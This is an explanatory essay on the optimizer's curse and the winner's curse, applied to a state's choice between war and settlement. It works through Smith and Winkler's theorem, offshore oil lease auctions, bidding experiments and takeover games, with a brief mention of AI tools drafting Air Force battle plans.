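# The optimizer's curse, the winner's curse and optimism about fighting

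## Estimates, errors and the choice between fighting and settling

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than that estimate. It can affect anyone who scores several options, picks the top one and expects it to be worth its score, even if every score is unbiased. A related problem in auctions is the winner's curse, the loss a bidder suffers by ignoring that the winner's estimate was one of the highest. Both matter to the study of war because a state choosing between fighting and settling also compares estimates, and it may attack because its estimate for fighting is too high.

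Suppose that two states dispute a province, and one is offered half of it without a fight. Its planner's staff has drawn up ten plans for taking the whole province by force and scored each on a scale where the whole province is worth 100 and the offer is worth 50. The scores run from 34 to 56, and the staff recommends the plan that scored 56. No one on the staff wants a war or has inflated a score. Does the planner still have a reason to doubt the 56?

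Smith and Winkler (2006) ask the same question about business in *The optimizer's curse*. In their example, which the blogger lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, analysts recommend an innovative investment to an executive and forecast a large gain. The analysis looks fair to her, but she is still sceptical.

A planner can realistically have ten plans to choose from. In DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise in 2025, AI tools wrote ten plans for striking a given set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that some of the AI plans were not fully viable because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account is more favorable. Henley's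 *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In the next exercise, DASH 3, the best tools reached 97 percent viability against 48 percent for human planners, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, though a viable plan can still be scored too highly.

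### What an honest estimate can get wrong

The 56 is a value estimate, the staff's calculated guess at what the plan is worth. It equals the plan's true value plus an error. Because a war ends in victory or defeat rather than a score, "true value" needs a definition. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes it to mean the expected value that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Suppose that analyst would give the plan a 62 percent chance of success and put the cost of fighting at 14. Victory then nets 86, defeat loses 14, and the average over many such wars is 48. The error in the staff's estimate is 56 minus 48, or +8. Losing the war would not prove that the staff had erred, because even the perfect analysis leaves a 38 percent chance of defeat.

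An estimate of this kind can go wrong in many ways. Geoffrey Blainey, the Australian historian and author of *The Causes of War* (1973), traced a state's perceived strength to seven factors, listed in a Hoover Institution review. They include the likely behaviour of outside nations, unity or discord on each side, and the economy's capacity to sustain the war. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a staff that slightly misjudges both an ally and the enemy's morale can easily be 8 points out on the total.

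An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero before any selection. Suppose five separate staffs, each with its own intelligence reports, score the plan whose true value is 48, and they return 40, 45, 48, 51 and 56. Four of the five are wrong, two of them by 8 points, yet the errors cancel and the average is 48. Because the definition applies before selection, it covers the five scores taken together but not the 56 once somebody has picked it for being the highest.

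The standard deviation measures how widely the errors scatter. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, about two out of three estimates of this plan will land between 42 and 54. A staff can be unbiased and still miss by a wide margin on most of the plans it scores.

Before the score arrived, the planner already knew something about the plan's likely value, perhaps that earlier attacks of this sort turned out to be worth 40 on average. An agent's prior is what it believes about an option's value before seeing the estimate, and here the prior centres on 40. A score of 56 is surprising given that prior, so the planner has to decide how much of the difference to attribute to the plan and how much to error.

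In auctions, a common value is one that is the same for everyone but that each party estimates from different information. *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives the example of a raw diamond. Every dealer who bids on it wants to cut it and sell the stones, so it is worth the same to all of them, say $20,000. But the dealers differ in expertise and in how long they had to examine it, so one may estimate $16,000 and another $25,000. The opposite is a private value, such as the pleasure of dinner with a celebrity. A bidder learns nothing about what the dinner is worth to him from other bidders' opinions. Most things sold at auction have both kinds of value. For an energy company bidding on a gas field, the size of the reservoir is a common value and the company's own extraction cost is a private one.

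War divides in much the same way. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, treat the probability of victory as commonly valued, because it depends on the strength of both armies and each side knows only its own. What the enemy knows about its own strength is therefore relevant to what a war is worth to the planner, just as the other dealers' opinions are relevant to what the diamond is worth. The enemy's private costs affect whether it will fight, but not what the planner gains if it does. The parallel with the diamond is imperfect, because all the dealers hope that the stone is a good one, whereas the two sides in a war face the same unknown probability but want it to move in opposite directions. If the attacker has a 62 percent chance of winning, the defender has a 38 percent chance.

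### Fighting against settling

The planner's decision comes down to one comparison. Write *p* for the probability of winning, *V* for the value of the prize, *c* for the cost of fighting and *s* for what the settlement pays. The agent fights if

*p* × *V* − *c* > *s*

and settles otherwise. The staff put the chance of success at 70 percent, so its estimate for the recommended plan is 0.70 × 100 − 14 = 56, which beats 50. Fey and Ramsay use the same comparison in their examples, with the prize scaled to 1 and the settlement fixed at one half for each side.

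By the same formula, with a cost of 14 and an offer of 50, attacking is better than settling only if *p* is above 0.64. The staff's estimate of 0.70 is above that threshold, but the true chance is 0.62. The error of 8 points therefore leads the planner to choose a war worth 48 over a settlement worth 50. If the enemy had offered only 40, the same error would not have changed the decision, because attacking would have been better even at the true 0.62. In this setting, an overestimate does harm when it puts the estimate above the threshold while the true chance is below it.

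Holding the settlement fixed is a simplification. Real offers are uncertain too, since the other side may cheat or make new demands, and Fey and Ramsay's general model allows the value of peace to vary with circumstances. With a fixed share, only the estimate of the value of fighting can be wrong. This makes the arithmetic easier but leaves out planners who go to war because they misjudged the value of peace.

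Here, optimism about fighting means an estimate of the payoff from fighting that is higher than the true expected payoff. The planner's estimate of 56 is optimistic in this sense. So is an estimate of 45 for a plan worth 35, although a planner with that estimate would accept a settlement worth 50. Political scientists often use the word differently. Fey and Ramsay call a country optimistic if, based only on its own information, it expects to do better by war than by settlement, and that expectation may be correct.

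### Why war is a puzzle

If fighting destroys value, both sides ought to be able to do better by dividing what they would otherwise fight over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states that can either agree on how to split $100 or spend $20 each on a war that gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state. Any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off, because war would destroy $40 that they could have shared. The argument assumes that the prize can be divided and that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, which Fearon considers modest assumptions. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a bargain that both would have preferred, not only that a state expected to gain from fighting. Fearon's main candidates are private information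 that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate, and promises that one side would later have reason to break.

Fearon quotes an older answer from Blainey: "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If each state in the $100 example is sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. This is called mutual optimism, in which each side, judging by its own information, expects to gain more from war than from settlement. Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning need only add up to more than 1, so they need not both be confident of victory. Suppose a settlement gives the weaker side 30 and the stronger side 70, and war costs each of them 5. If the weaker side puts its chances at 45 percent and the stronger side puts its own at 80 percent,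 they value war at 40 and 75, and both prefer it to the settlement.

Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. These two probabilities add up to nearly 1.5. Because Russia was so confident, it refused to make real concessions. The Japanese estimate rested on far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's.

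### Selection and wishful thinking

Blainey blamed states' overly high estimates on the mood of nations and their leaders. He wrote of "moods which cannot be grounded in fact" and believed that most nations went to war with "an unjustified degree of optimism", a view Lehmann quotes in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition of Blainey's book. Lehmann gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to be over in weeks. In a passage from his book on overconfidence and war, quoted by the Indian magazine Frontline, Dominic Johnson describes positive illusions as self-deception in which the accurate information is present but stays hidden in the subconscious.

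Wishful thinking affects an estimate while someone is making it, pushing the figure in the direction the estimator would like. A staff that wanted war might score a plan worth 48 at 53 on average, however often it repeated the exercise, so its estimates would be statistically biased.

Selection produces optimism without any such push. Smith and Winkler write that decision makers should expect disappointment "not because of any inherent bias in the estimates themselves" but because of how they choose among them. Suppose the planner draws one of the ten plans from a hat before anyone has scored them, and only then asks for its score. An honest staff's score will be right on average, but a staff that wants war will still score the plan too high, because the draw removes selection and not wishful thinking. Replacing the staff with neutral outsiders would remove the wishful thinking but leave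 the selection, so a planner who has checked everyone's motives still has to correct the 56 for selection. A real planner may face both problems at once, and a single disappointing war will not show which of them caused the disappointment.

Selection also fits awkwardly into the usual list of reasons why states misjudge their chances. Fearon gives three: emotional commitments, the complexity of the world, and private information. He accepts only private information as an explanation that works for fully rational leaders, because he holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. A planner who takes the 56 at face value has no emotional stake and may have no secrets either, but ignores the fact that the number was picked for being high. This mistake is probably closest to Fearon's second reason, since he treats trouble with complexity as a limit on reasoning,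 and a planner who reasoned without limits would allow for how the number was chosen.

Selection can enter such a decision in different ways, depending on who does the selecting. The planner with ten plans chooses the one with the highest score, and that choice determines which of the ten errors matters. At the diamond auction, each dealer makes a single estimate of the same stone and has nothing to compare it with, but the stone goes to the highest bidder, so the selection happens among the dealers. Several states that could all strike the same target are in a similar position. An opponent's choice can also reveal information. A state may have only one plan, one estimate and one enemy, but if that enemy knows its own strength and has just turned down a generous offer or passed up a chance to attack, its decision is evidence about the balance of forces that the staff did not have when they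 scored the plan.

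## Three options of equal value: the optimizer's curse

Suppose that three investments are each worth nothing, but the analyst comparing them does not know it. Her estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. She recommends the investment with the highest estimate, which will be about $850,000 on average. An executive who believes her estimate will, on average, expect to gain that much from an investment worth nothing. The example is Smith and Winkler's, and Ben-Haim works through it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

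The highest of the three estimates is below zero only if all three are. Each has an even chance of being below zero, so this happens one time in eight, and the executive sees a positive number the other seven times. The same reasoning gives the full distribution of the highest estimate. If *F*(*v*) is the probability that a single estimate is no higher than *v*, the probability that all *n* of them are no higher than *v* is *F*(*v*) raised to the power *n*. For three bell-curve estimates, the average of the highest is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations.

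The result holds for any true value the three options share, not only zero. If all three were worth $10 million and the standard deviation of the estimates were $2 million, the highest estimate would average $11.7 million. Halving the standard deviation would halve the expected disappointment, but more precise estimates are expensive. Smith and Winkler imagine a $50,000 consulting study of options whose true values might cost millions to calculate.

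### Why ten options are not ten times worse

Expected disappointment increases with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Smith and Winkler calculated it for sets of up to ten equally good options:

| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

An additional option raises the highest estimate only if its own estimate exceeds all the others. Among three equally good options, the third does so one time in three, and its estimate then exceeds the next highest by 0.85 on average. Adding it therefore raises the average highest estimate by a third of 0.85, or 0.28. The tenth option has the highest estimate only one time in ten, and the average margin is smaller, about 0.54, because large errors are so rare on a bell curve that the top two estimates in a big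 group tend to be close together. The tenth option therefore adds a tenth of 0.54, or about 0.05, which is less than a fifth of what the third added.

With 30 options the disappointment is only about twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Doubling the disappointment expected with ten options would take nearly 600 options. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses the effect as the size of the noise multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of competing options. For someone with many options and rough estimates, the size of the noise usually matters more, because tripling the noise triples the disappointment, while going from ten options to 30 increases it by about a third.

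The growth is slow partly because the errors follow a bell curve. If an analyst occasionally makes an enormous error, perhaps by misplacing a decimal point, a long list of options is likely to contain one. If that error favors the option, she will probably recommend it.

### The theorem and its two inequalities

Smith and Winkler also proved that the effect does not require equally good options or bell-curve errors. Write *μ* for an option's true value and *x* for its estimate. Let "chosen" stand for the option with the highest estimate and "best" for the option with the highest true value, which may or may not be the same one. The theorem states that if the estimates are unbiased, the expected disappointment is never negative:

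E[*x*(chosen) − *μ*(chosen)] ≥ 0

where E means the average over all the errors that might have occurred. The proof compares the disappointment with the error in the estimate of the best option:

*x*(chosen) − *μ*(chosen) ≥ *x*(chosen) − *μ*(best) ≥ *x*(best) − *μ*(best)

The expression on the left is the disappointment. The middle expression subtracts the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. No option is worth more than the best one, so the middle expression is no larger than the left. The expression on the right replaces the highest estimate with the estimate of the best option, which cannot be higher. So the disappointment is always at least as large as the error in the estimate of the best option. That error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment averages zero or more.

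Suppose three options are worth 10, 8 and 5, and their estimates are 9, 12 and 4. The analyst picks the second option and will be disappointed by 12 − 8 = 4. The middle expression is 12 − 10 = 2, and the error on the best option is 9 − 10 = −1. Other errors could give different numbers, but the first would never be less than the second, nor the second less than the third.

The proof can rely on unbiasedness for the best option but not for the chosen one, because the true values alone determine which option is best, while the errors help to determine which one the analyst chooses. A positive error makes an option more likely to be chosen.

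The proof assumes nothing about the errors except that they are unbiased. They can be lopsided, correlated, and larger for some options than for others. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the disappointment will be. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that goes through the proof, adds that the average disappointment is exactly zero only if there is no chance of picking the wrong option. To cover ties, the condition should be that one particular option among the truly best is certain to have the highest estimate, or to share it. Three equally good options fail this test because any of them can end up with the highest estimate, even though no choice among them is wrong.

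If the estimates are biased, the theorem no longer applies, and the executive may on average be either disappointed or pleasantly surprised. When a cautious analyst underrates everything by one standard deviation, the best-looking of three worthless options will have an average score of −0.15, and the executive will on average be pleasantly surprised. Uneven bias is more dangerous. If an analyst overrates new technologies and underrates old ones by the same amount, her errors average zero across the whole list, but the new technologies will cluster at the top, and the chosen option's score will tend to be inflated by her bias as well as by chance. *Decision System Engineering* makes a similar point about auctions, where differences in bidders' biases help to determine who wins.

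*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments with a statistical model, constructs an extreme example. The model is accurate on past data but has the wrong form, and the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing, so the whole predicted gain is an error. Accuracy on past data gives little protection here, because choosing the highest prediction selects the treatments for which the model is most wrong.

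### When one option really is better

According to Smith and Winkler, equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because the options would be indistinguishable even with perfect estimates. To test unequal values, they gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1. As Δ grows, the best option is more likely to get the highest estimate, and the disappointment falls.

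The figures in the 2006 paper made it fall much too fast. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the problem, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced it to an error in their simulation model. At a separation of 1.0 the paper had put the expected disappointment at 0.22, and the correct figure is 0.54. The probabilities of choosing correctly were right all along. The corrected results include these:

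| Separation between neighboring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 87% | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 |

The correction does not describe the error in the simulation. But the old figures are almost exactly the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option, when they should be the highest estimate minus the true value of the option chosen. The first difference is the middle expression in the proof, and it leaves out the part of the disappointment that comes from picking an inferior option.

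When the options are about a standard deviation apart, nearly two thirds of the curse remains, whereas someone relying on the original figures would conclude that it almost disappears. The analyst now picks the best option about three times in four. Choosing correctly does not prevent disappointment, because the best option is more likely to rank first when its own estimate is too high.

When the separation is 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, and the option chosen is worth about 0.68 on average. That is well below the estimate but much better than 0, the average value of an option drawn at random. The best option is worth 1, so always choosing it would add only another 0.32. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the analyst has no other reason to prefer one option, she can do no better than pick the one with the highest estimate, and her only mistake would be to expect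 1.22 from it.

Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses the same distinction. In his view, the problem is that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad. Researchers who study experiments also treat finding the best option and estimating its value as separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the right correction depends on which of several such aims the decision-maker has.

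The ranking itself can be wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. A high but very rough estimate may deserve less trust than a slightly lower, more precise one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that a Bayesian adjustment can reverse their order, and Smith and Winkler recommend such an adjustment too.

### Errors that the options share

The errors in the numerical examples so far have been independent, but errors in real estimates seldom are. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company with several strategies for developing the same oil field. All the estimates depend on one figure for the amount of oil in the ground, so if that figure is too high, every strategy looks too good. Similarly, different plans for one research project may share an estimate of the chance that the technology will work.

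To show the effect, they use two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Let that amount be 10. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, and in three of them at least one estimate is too high. The analyst picks the option with the higher estimate, so she overestimates by 10 in those three cases and underestimates by 10 only when both estimates are low. Her average error is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = +5.

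If the two errors are always the same, there is nothing for selection to exploit. Half the time both estimates are too high, half the time both are too low, and the average error of the chosen one is zero. Smith and Winkler expect negative correlation to have the opposite effect and increase the disappointment. In the extreme case, where one estimate is always high when the other is low, the analyst picks the high one every time:

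| | Independent errors | Identical errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates too high | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| One too high, one too low | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Both too low | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Average error of the chosen estimate | +5 | 0 | +10 |

Most real cases lie somewhere between independent and identical errors. If the options are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve, with the same positive correlation *ρ* between every pair, the expected disappointment is the figure for independent errors times √(1 − *ρ*). For three options, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the result from 0.85 to 0.60, and a correlation of 0.75 halves the original figure. Smith and Winkler think errors are usually positively correlated, so the figures for independent errors are probably too high when the options are variations on one idea.

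This does not make the individual estimates more accurate. With identical errors, the analyst in the two-option example is still wrong by 10 every time. Selection no longer pushes her errors in one direction, so they cancel over many decisions. But a company that develops only one oil field does not benefit from this cancelling. If its estimate of the oil in the ground is too high, it will be disappointed whichever strategy it picks.

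### Capital projects and postdecision surprise

The idea predates the term "optimizer's curse". *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (Brown, 1974) applied it to companies that consider many investment projects and fund only a few. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) summarizes Brown's argument that the funded projects will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. The rejected projects include many that the company underestimated, but it never discovers those errors because it never builds the projects.

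In Brown's setting, a company can evaluate a single project and go ahead only if the estimate is high enough. Suppose the project is truly worth 0, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and the company invests whenever the estimate is positive. It will invest half the time, and the estimates in those cases will average 0.80. Applying a minimum to one project's estimate therefore produces almost as much disappointment as choosing among three equal options.

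Managers had noticed that forecasts run high. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen 1992) cites a survey by Pruitt and Gitman of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies. Eighty percent of the officers thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Asked why, 37 percent said it was intentional and 36 percent blamed inexperience. Both explanations are plausible, but selection alone would give the same impression to an officer who judges forecasts by how funded projects turned out. The survey cannot separate these causes.

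Harrison and March (1984) took the idea beyond finance ten years after Brown, in an article on postdecision surprise, their name for the difference between what a decision brings and what the decision-maker expected. Thaler reports that they showed decision-makers will be disappointed on average whenever a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. He illustrates this with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

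Smith and Winkler cite both articles and use Harrison and March's definition of surprise. That definition uses the actual outcome, which also depends on luck, so the curse is visible only as an average over many decisions.

In 2007, a year after their paper, Gelman published an article with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu that had independently reached much the same result. They studied a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation and the decision-maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Gelman explains that the errors do not cancel when an analyst averages over all the situations to value the whole tree, because in every situation the choice favors whichever option looks good. If the two options are always equally good and their estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the analyst will overvalue the tree by 0.56 on average, however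 many situations it contains.

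## Oil leases and takeover bids: the winner's curse

In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published an explanation of why offshore oil leases had been such a poor investment. A lease gave a company the right to drill on one tract of seabed. The government sold leases by sealed bid, and the highest bidder won and paid what it had bid. The Gulf of Mexico seemed to hold plenty of oil and gas, but Thaler reports that, excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper, the industry had earned less there than a credit union would have paid. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco looked into the matter partly to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years.

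The engineers argued that a company's estimates could be right on average and still be too high on the tracts it won. A company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, so its low estimates do not offset its high ones. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, the engineers' article, *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, introduced the term "winner's curse". A later mathematical paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, tested the argument in a formal model and found that it holds well beyond oil leases.

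The bids showed how widely the companies disagreed. On 10 September 1969 Alaska sold leases on its North Slope, where drillers had just found one of the largest oil deposits on Earth. Alaska Division of Oil and Gas' *Summary of State Competitive Oil and Gas Lease Sales* puts the winning bids at $900,041,605 for 164 tracts. The second-highest bids totaled only $370 million, a figure Thaler takes from the engineers' article. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 percent. The engineers calculated that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four out of five leases, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*.

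These figures suggest that experts who looked at the same ground valued it very differently, and the more estimates differ, the further off the highest one is likely to be. The figures don't prove that anyone overpaid. The second-highest bid doesn't measure what a tract is worth, and no company could know beforehand how low its rivals would bid. Thaler calls the figures consistent with a winner's curse but accepts that they don't show irrational bidding.

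### What winning reveals

Suppose five companies bid on one tract. Each pays for a seismic survey, which gives an estimate within $12 million of the true value, and every error in that range is equally likely. Before the surveys, the companies have no reason to think one value more likely than another. One company's estimate is $60 million. Based on that estimate alone, the tract is worth between $48 million and $72 million, and $60 million on average.

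If companies with higher estimates make higher bids, this company will win only if the other four surveys all gave less than $60 million. Each of those lower estimates is evidence that $60 million is too high. With *μ* for the true value and *x* for the company's own estimate,

E[*μ* given *x* and winning] < E[*μ* given *x*]

The size of the difference depends on the number of bidders. Five errors scattered at random over a range of $24 million divide it into six gaps, which average $4 million each. The largest error is therefore +$8 million on average, $4 million below the top of the range. If the company wins, it should expect the tract to be worth $52 million.

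A company that overlooks this might take $4 million off its estimate to leave room for a profit. If all five companies do the same, the winner's estimate before that deduction will be $8 million too high on average, even though every survey was unbiased. The winner will therefore bid $4 million too much on average and lose that amount.

Economists call bidding below one's estimate "shading" the bid. A rational company deducts $8 million for what it would learn from winning, and then a further amount for profit, because a company that pays exactly what a tract is worth gains nothing. Competition limits that profit, since a company that deducts too much will lose to a rival with a slightly lower estimate. The usual standard for rational bidding is an equilibrium, in which no company can gain by changing how it bids if the others don't change. In this example the equilibrium profit with five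 bidders is $4 million, so a company with an estimate of $60 million bids $48 million.

| Number of bidders | Deduction for what winning reveals | Deduction for profit | Bid on an estimate of $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 million | $8 million | $48 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $6 million | $48 million |
| 5 | $8 million | $4 million | $48 million |
| 7 | $9 million | $3 million | $48 million |
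| 11 | $10 million | $2 million | $48 million |

The two deductions add up to exactly $12 million in every row only because all errors in the range are equally likely. With other kinds of error, the bid can rise or fall as rivals join, but the first deduction always grows. The Arco engineers wrote that someone who wins a tract against 50 others should feel ill. A company that thinks only about the competition will miss that deduction. It will see ten rivals as a reason to accept a smaller profit and bid closer to $60 million, when the most it can pay without expecting a loss has fallen to $50 million.

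The need for caution is easier to see in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid, so bidders have no reason to lower their bids to increase their profit. In equilibrium, the company with the $60 million estimate would bid $56 million against two rivals and about $51 million against six.

### Jars of coins and random numbers

Bazerman and Samuelson tested for the winner's curse among MBA students at Boston University in an experiment published in 1983. They auctioned jars of pennies, nickels or paper clips, each worth exactly $8, in 48 sealed-bid auctions, and offered a $2 prize for the best guess of a jar's value. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, reports that the guesses averaged only $5.13. But the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. Although the students tended to underestimate the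 jars' value, selecting the highest bid more than offset that bias. A few wildly inflated bids contributed to the result, though, and the students got no feedback until the experiment was over.

Kagel and Levin (1986) gave their bidders feedback by revealing the true value and everyone's bids and estimates after each auction. As in the example above, the experimenters drew the value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it. Bidders started with some cash and had to drop out if they lost it. In a related set of experiments, beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 40 percent of them went bankrupt.

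People who had already taken part in at least one such experiment did better, but only in small groups:

| | 3–4 bidders | 6–7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per auction | $4.32 | −$0.54 |
| Profit predicted for equilibrium bidding | $7.48 | $4.82 |
| Winning bids too high to break even on average | 19% | 54% |

Profits should have fallen in the larger groups, but not below zero. The bidders bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, though in equilibrium they would not have. They had apparently learned roughly how much to deduct against two or three rivals, but not that the deduction depends on the number of rivals. Kagel and his colleagues found that bids stayed the same as rivals joined second-price auctions, where they should clearly fall.

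Hansen and Lott (1991) suggested that overbidding might instead be a rational gamble by bidders with little to lose, since no one could lose more than their starting cash. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had enough cash to make such gambles unprofitable, and that limited losses would encourage overbidding most in small groups, where they saw less of it than in large ones. Lind and Plott then found much the same losses in an experiment that gave bidders a steady income from other auctions, so that hardly anyone went bankrupt.

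Kagel credits an experiment by Holt and Sherman with ruling out the idea that people overbid simply because they enjoy winning, and his own work with Levin also points to mistaken estimates. When Kagel and Levin announced the lowest estimate to everyone in a large group, the seller's revenue fell by $1.79 per auction, although in equilibrium it should have risen by $1.78. They concluded that the announcement had made the most optimistic bidders reconsider. Most people probably make some allowance for the curse, but too little. Lind and Plott found that bids were closer to the equilibrium than to what completely naive bidders would offer, even in auctions where the winners lost money.

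### A takeover with one bidder

A buyer can suffer the winner's curse even without rival bidders. In a game that Samuelson and Bazerman published in 1985, Company A wants to buy Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its present owners, T may be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share, with every value equally likely. It is worth 50% more to A than to them. A must make a single offer before the exploration results come in. T will know the results when it replies, and will accept any offer at or above its value to the present owners.

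Thaler describes how people typically approach the problem. T is worth $50 on average to its owners and therefore $75 to A, so an offer somewhere in between ought to leave both sides better off. But T accepts an offer of $60 only if it is worth $60 or less to its owners. The companies that A can buy at that price are worth $30 on average to their owners and $45 to A, so A loses $15 on average when T accepts. For any offer *b* up to $100, the average value to A of a company that accepts is

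1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b*

A therefore loses a quarter of the price on average, whatever it offers, and does best to offer nothing. This is odd, because T is always worth more to A than to its owners. The trade fails because the owners know what T is worth and A does not. A could expect to profit from an offer in this range only if T were worth more than twice as much to A as to its owners.

More than 90 percent of the participants made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Playing for real money lowered the offers only a little, and repetition did not help much either. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll (1987) had 69 MBA students at Northwestern University play the game 20 times, for money and with full feedback after each round. Five learned to offer a dollar or less, starting on average in the eighth round. The rest showed no sign of learning. The feedback may have been too noisy.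 With an offer of $60, A fails to buy in 40 percent of rounds, loses money in another 40 percent and makes a profit in 20 percent, so a few lucky rounds could easily make the offer look sensible.

A's estimate of $75 is correct for the average company. The selection comes entirely from T, which uses information that A lacks to decide whether to sell. A has not picked the company from a list or outbid anyone. The same kind of selection can occur when a state has to interpret its enemy's choices.

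Real takeovers fit this pattern in that the target's shareholders usually make large gains, while the buyer gains little or nothing. Richard Roll (1986) suggested that a firm estimates what a target is worth and bids only if its estimate is above the market price. If the market price is about right, the firms that bid will be the ones that have overestimated. This is the same mechanism as in Brown's investment projects, with the market price as the minimum an estimate has to exceed.

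### Do experienced companies adjust?

Many economists doubted that oil companies would keep making such an expensive mistake. Kagel mentions a simpler explanation for the companies' complaints, that talk of a curse might persuade rivals to bid less in future sales. Arco did at least change how it bid. Capen recalled that Arco's bidding model had made reasonable projections of how many leases the company would buy and how much it would spend.

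Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran laboratory auctions with managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their work, and the managers did no better than students. The experimenters thought that the managers relied on rules of thumb that protected them in their own industry but did not carry over to an unfamiliar auction. If so, experienced companies could still bid sensibly in auctions they know well. Researchers can check this in lease sales by comparing what a company bid with what the tract later produced.

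The returns alone do not settle whether winning bidders suffered the curse. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983) studied 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969 and found that 62 percent were dry and that the average lease lost $192,128 at a discount rate of 12.5 percent. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied much the same sales and found an average profit of $1.63 million per lease in 1972 dollars, but they used a discount rate of 5 percent after inflation and changed other assumptions too. Thaler counts a profit smaller than the winner expected as a milder form of the curse, but nobody recorded what the winners expected.

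Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also calculated what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it had offered. This removes the effect of rivals outbidding the company on some tracts. Shell made $3.25 million per tract on the leases it won and would have made $5.09 million per tract if it had won them all. For all bidders together, the figures were $1.63 million and $3.76 million. The tracts that companies won were therefore worse bargains than the ones they lost, as the engineers had argued. But 13 of the 18 companies and bidding groups still made money on the tracts they won, so most had probably bid far enough below their estimates to avoid a loss.

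Texaco's estimates, by contrast, seem to have been too high in general, not only on the tracts where it outbid its rivals. It lost $8.50 million per tract on the leases it won, and would have lost $1.18 million per tract even if it had won every tract it bid on.

A company can avoid a loss and still bid too much. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau scaled each company's bids up or down, left its rivals' bids unchanged, and found that 12 of the 18 companies would have earned more by bidding less. Standard Oil of California would have made $358 million instead of $196 million by cutting its bids to 30 percent of their actual level. Shell would have gained only about $24 million from its best adjustment, a cut of 15 percent. These calculations use hindsight, and in a few cases one or two tracts had a large effect on the result.

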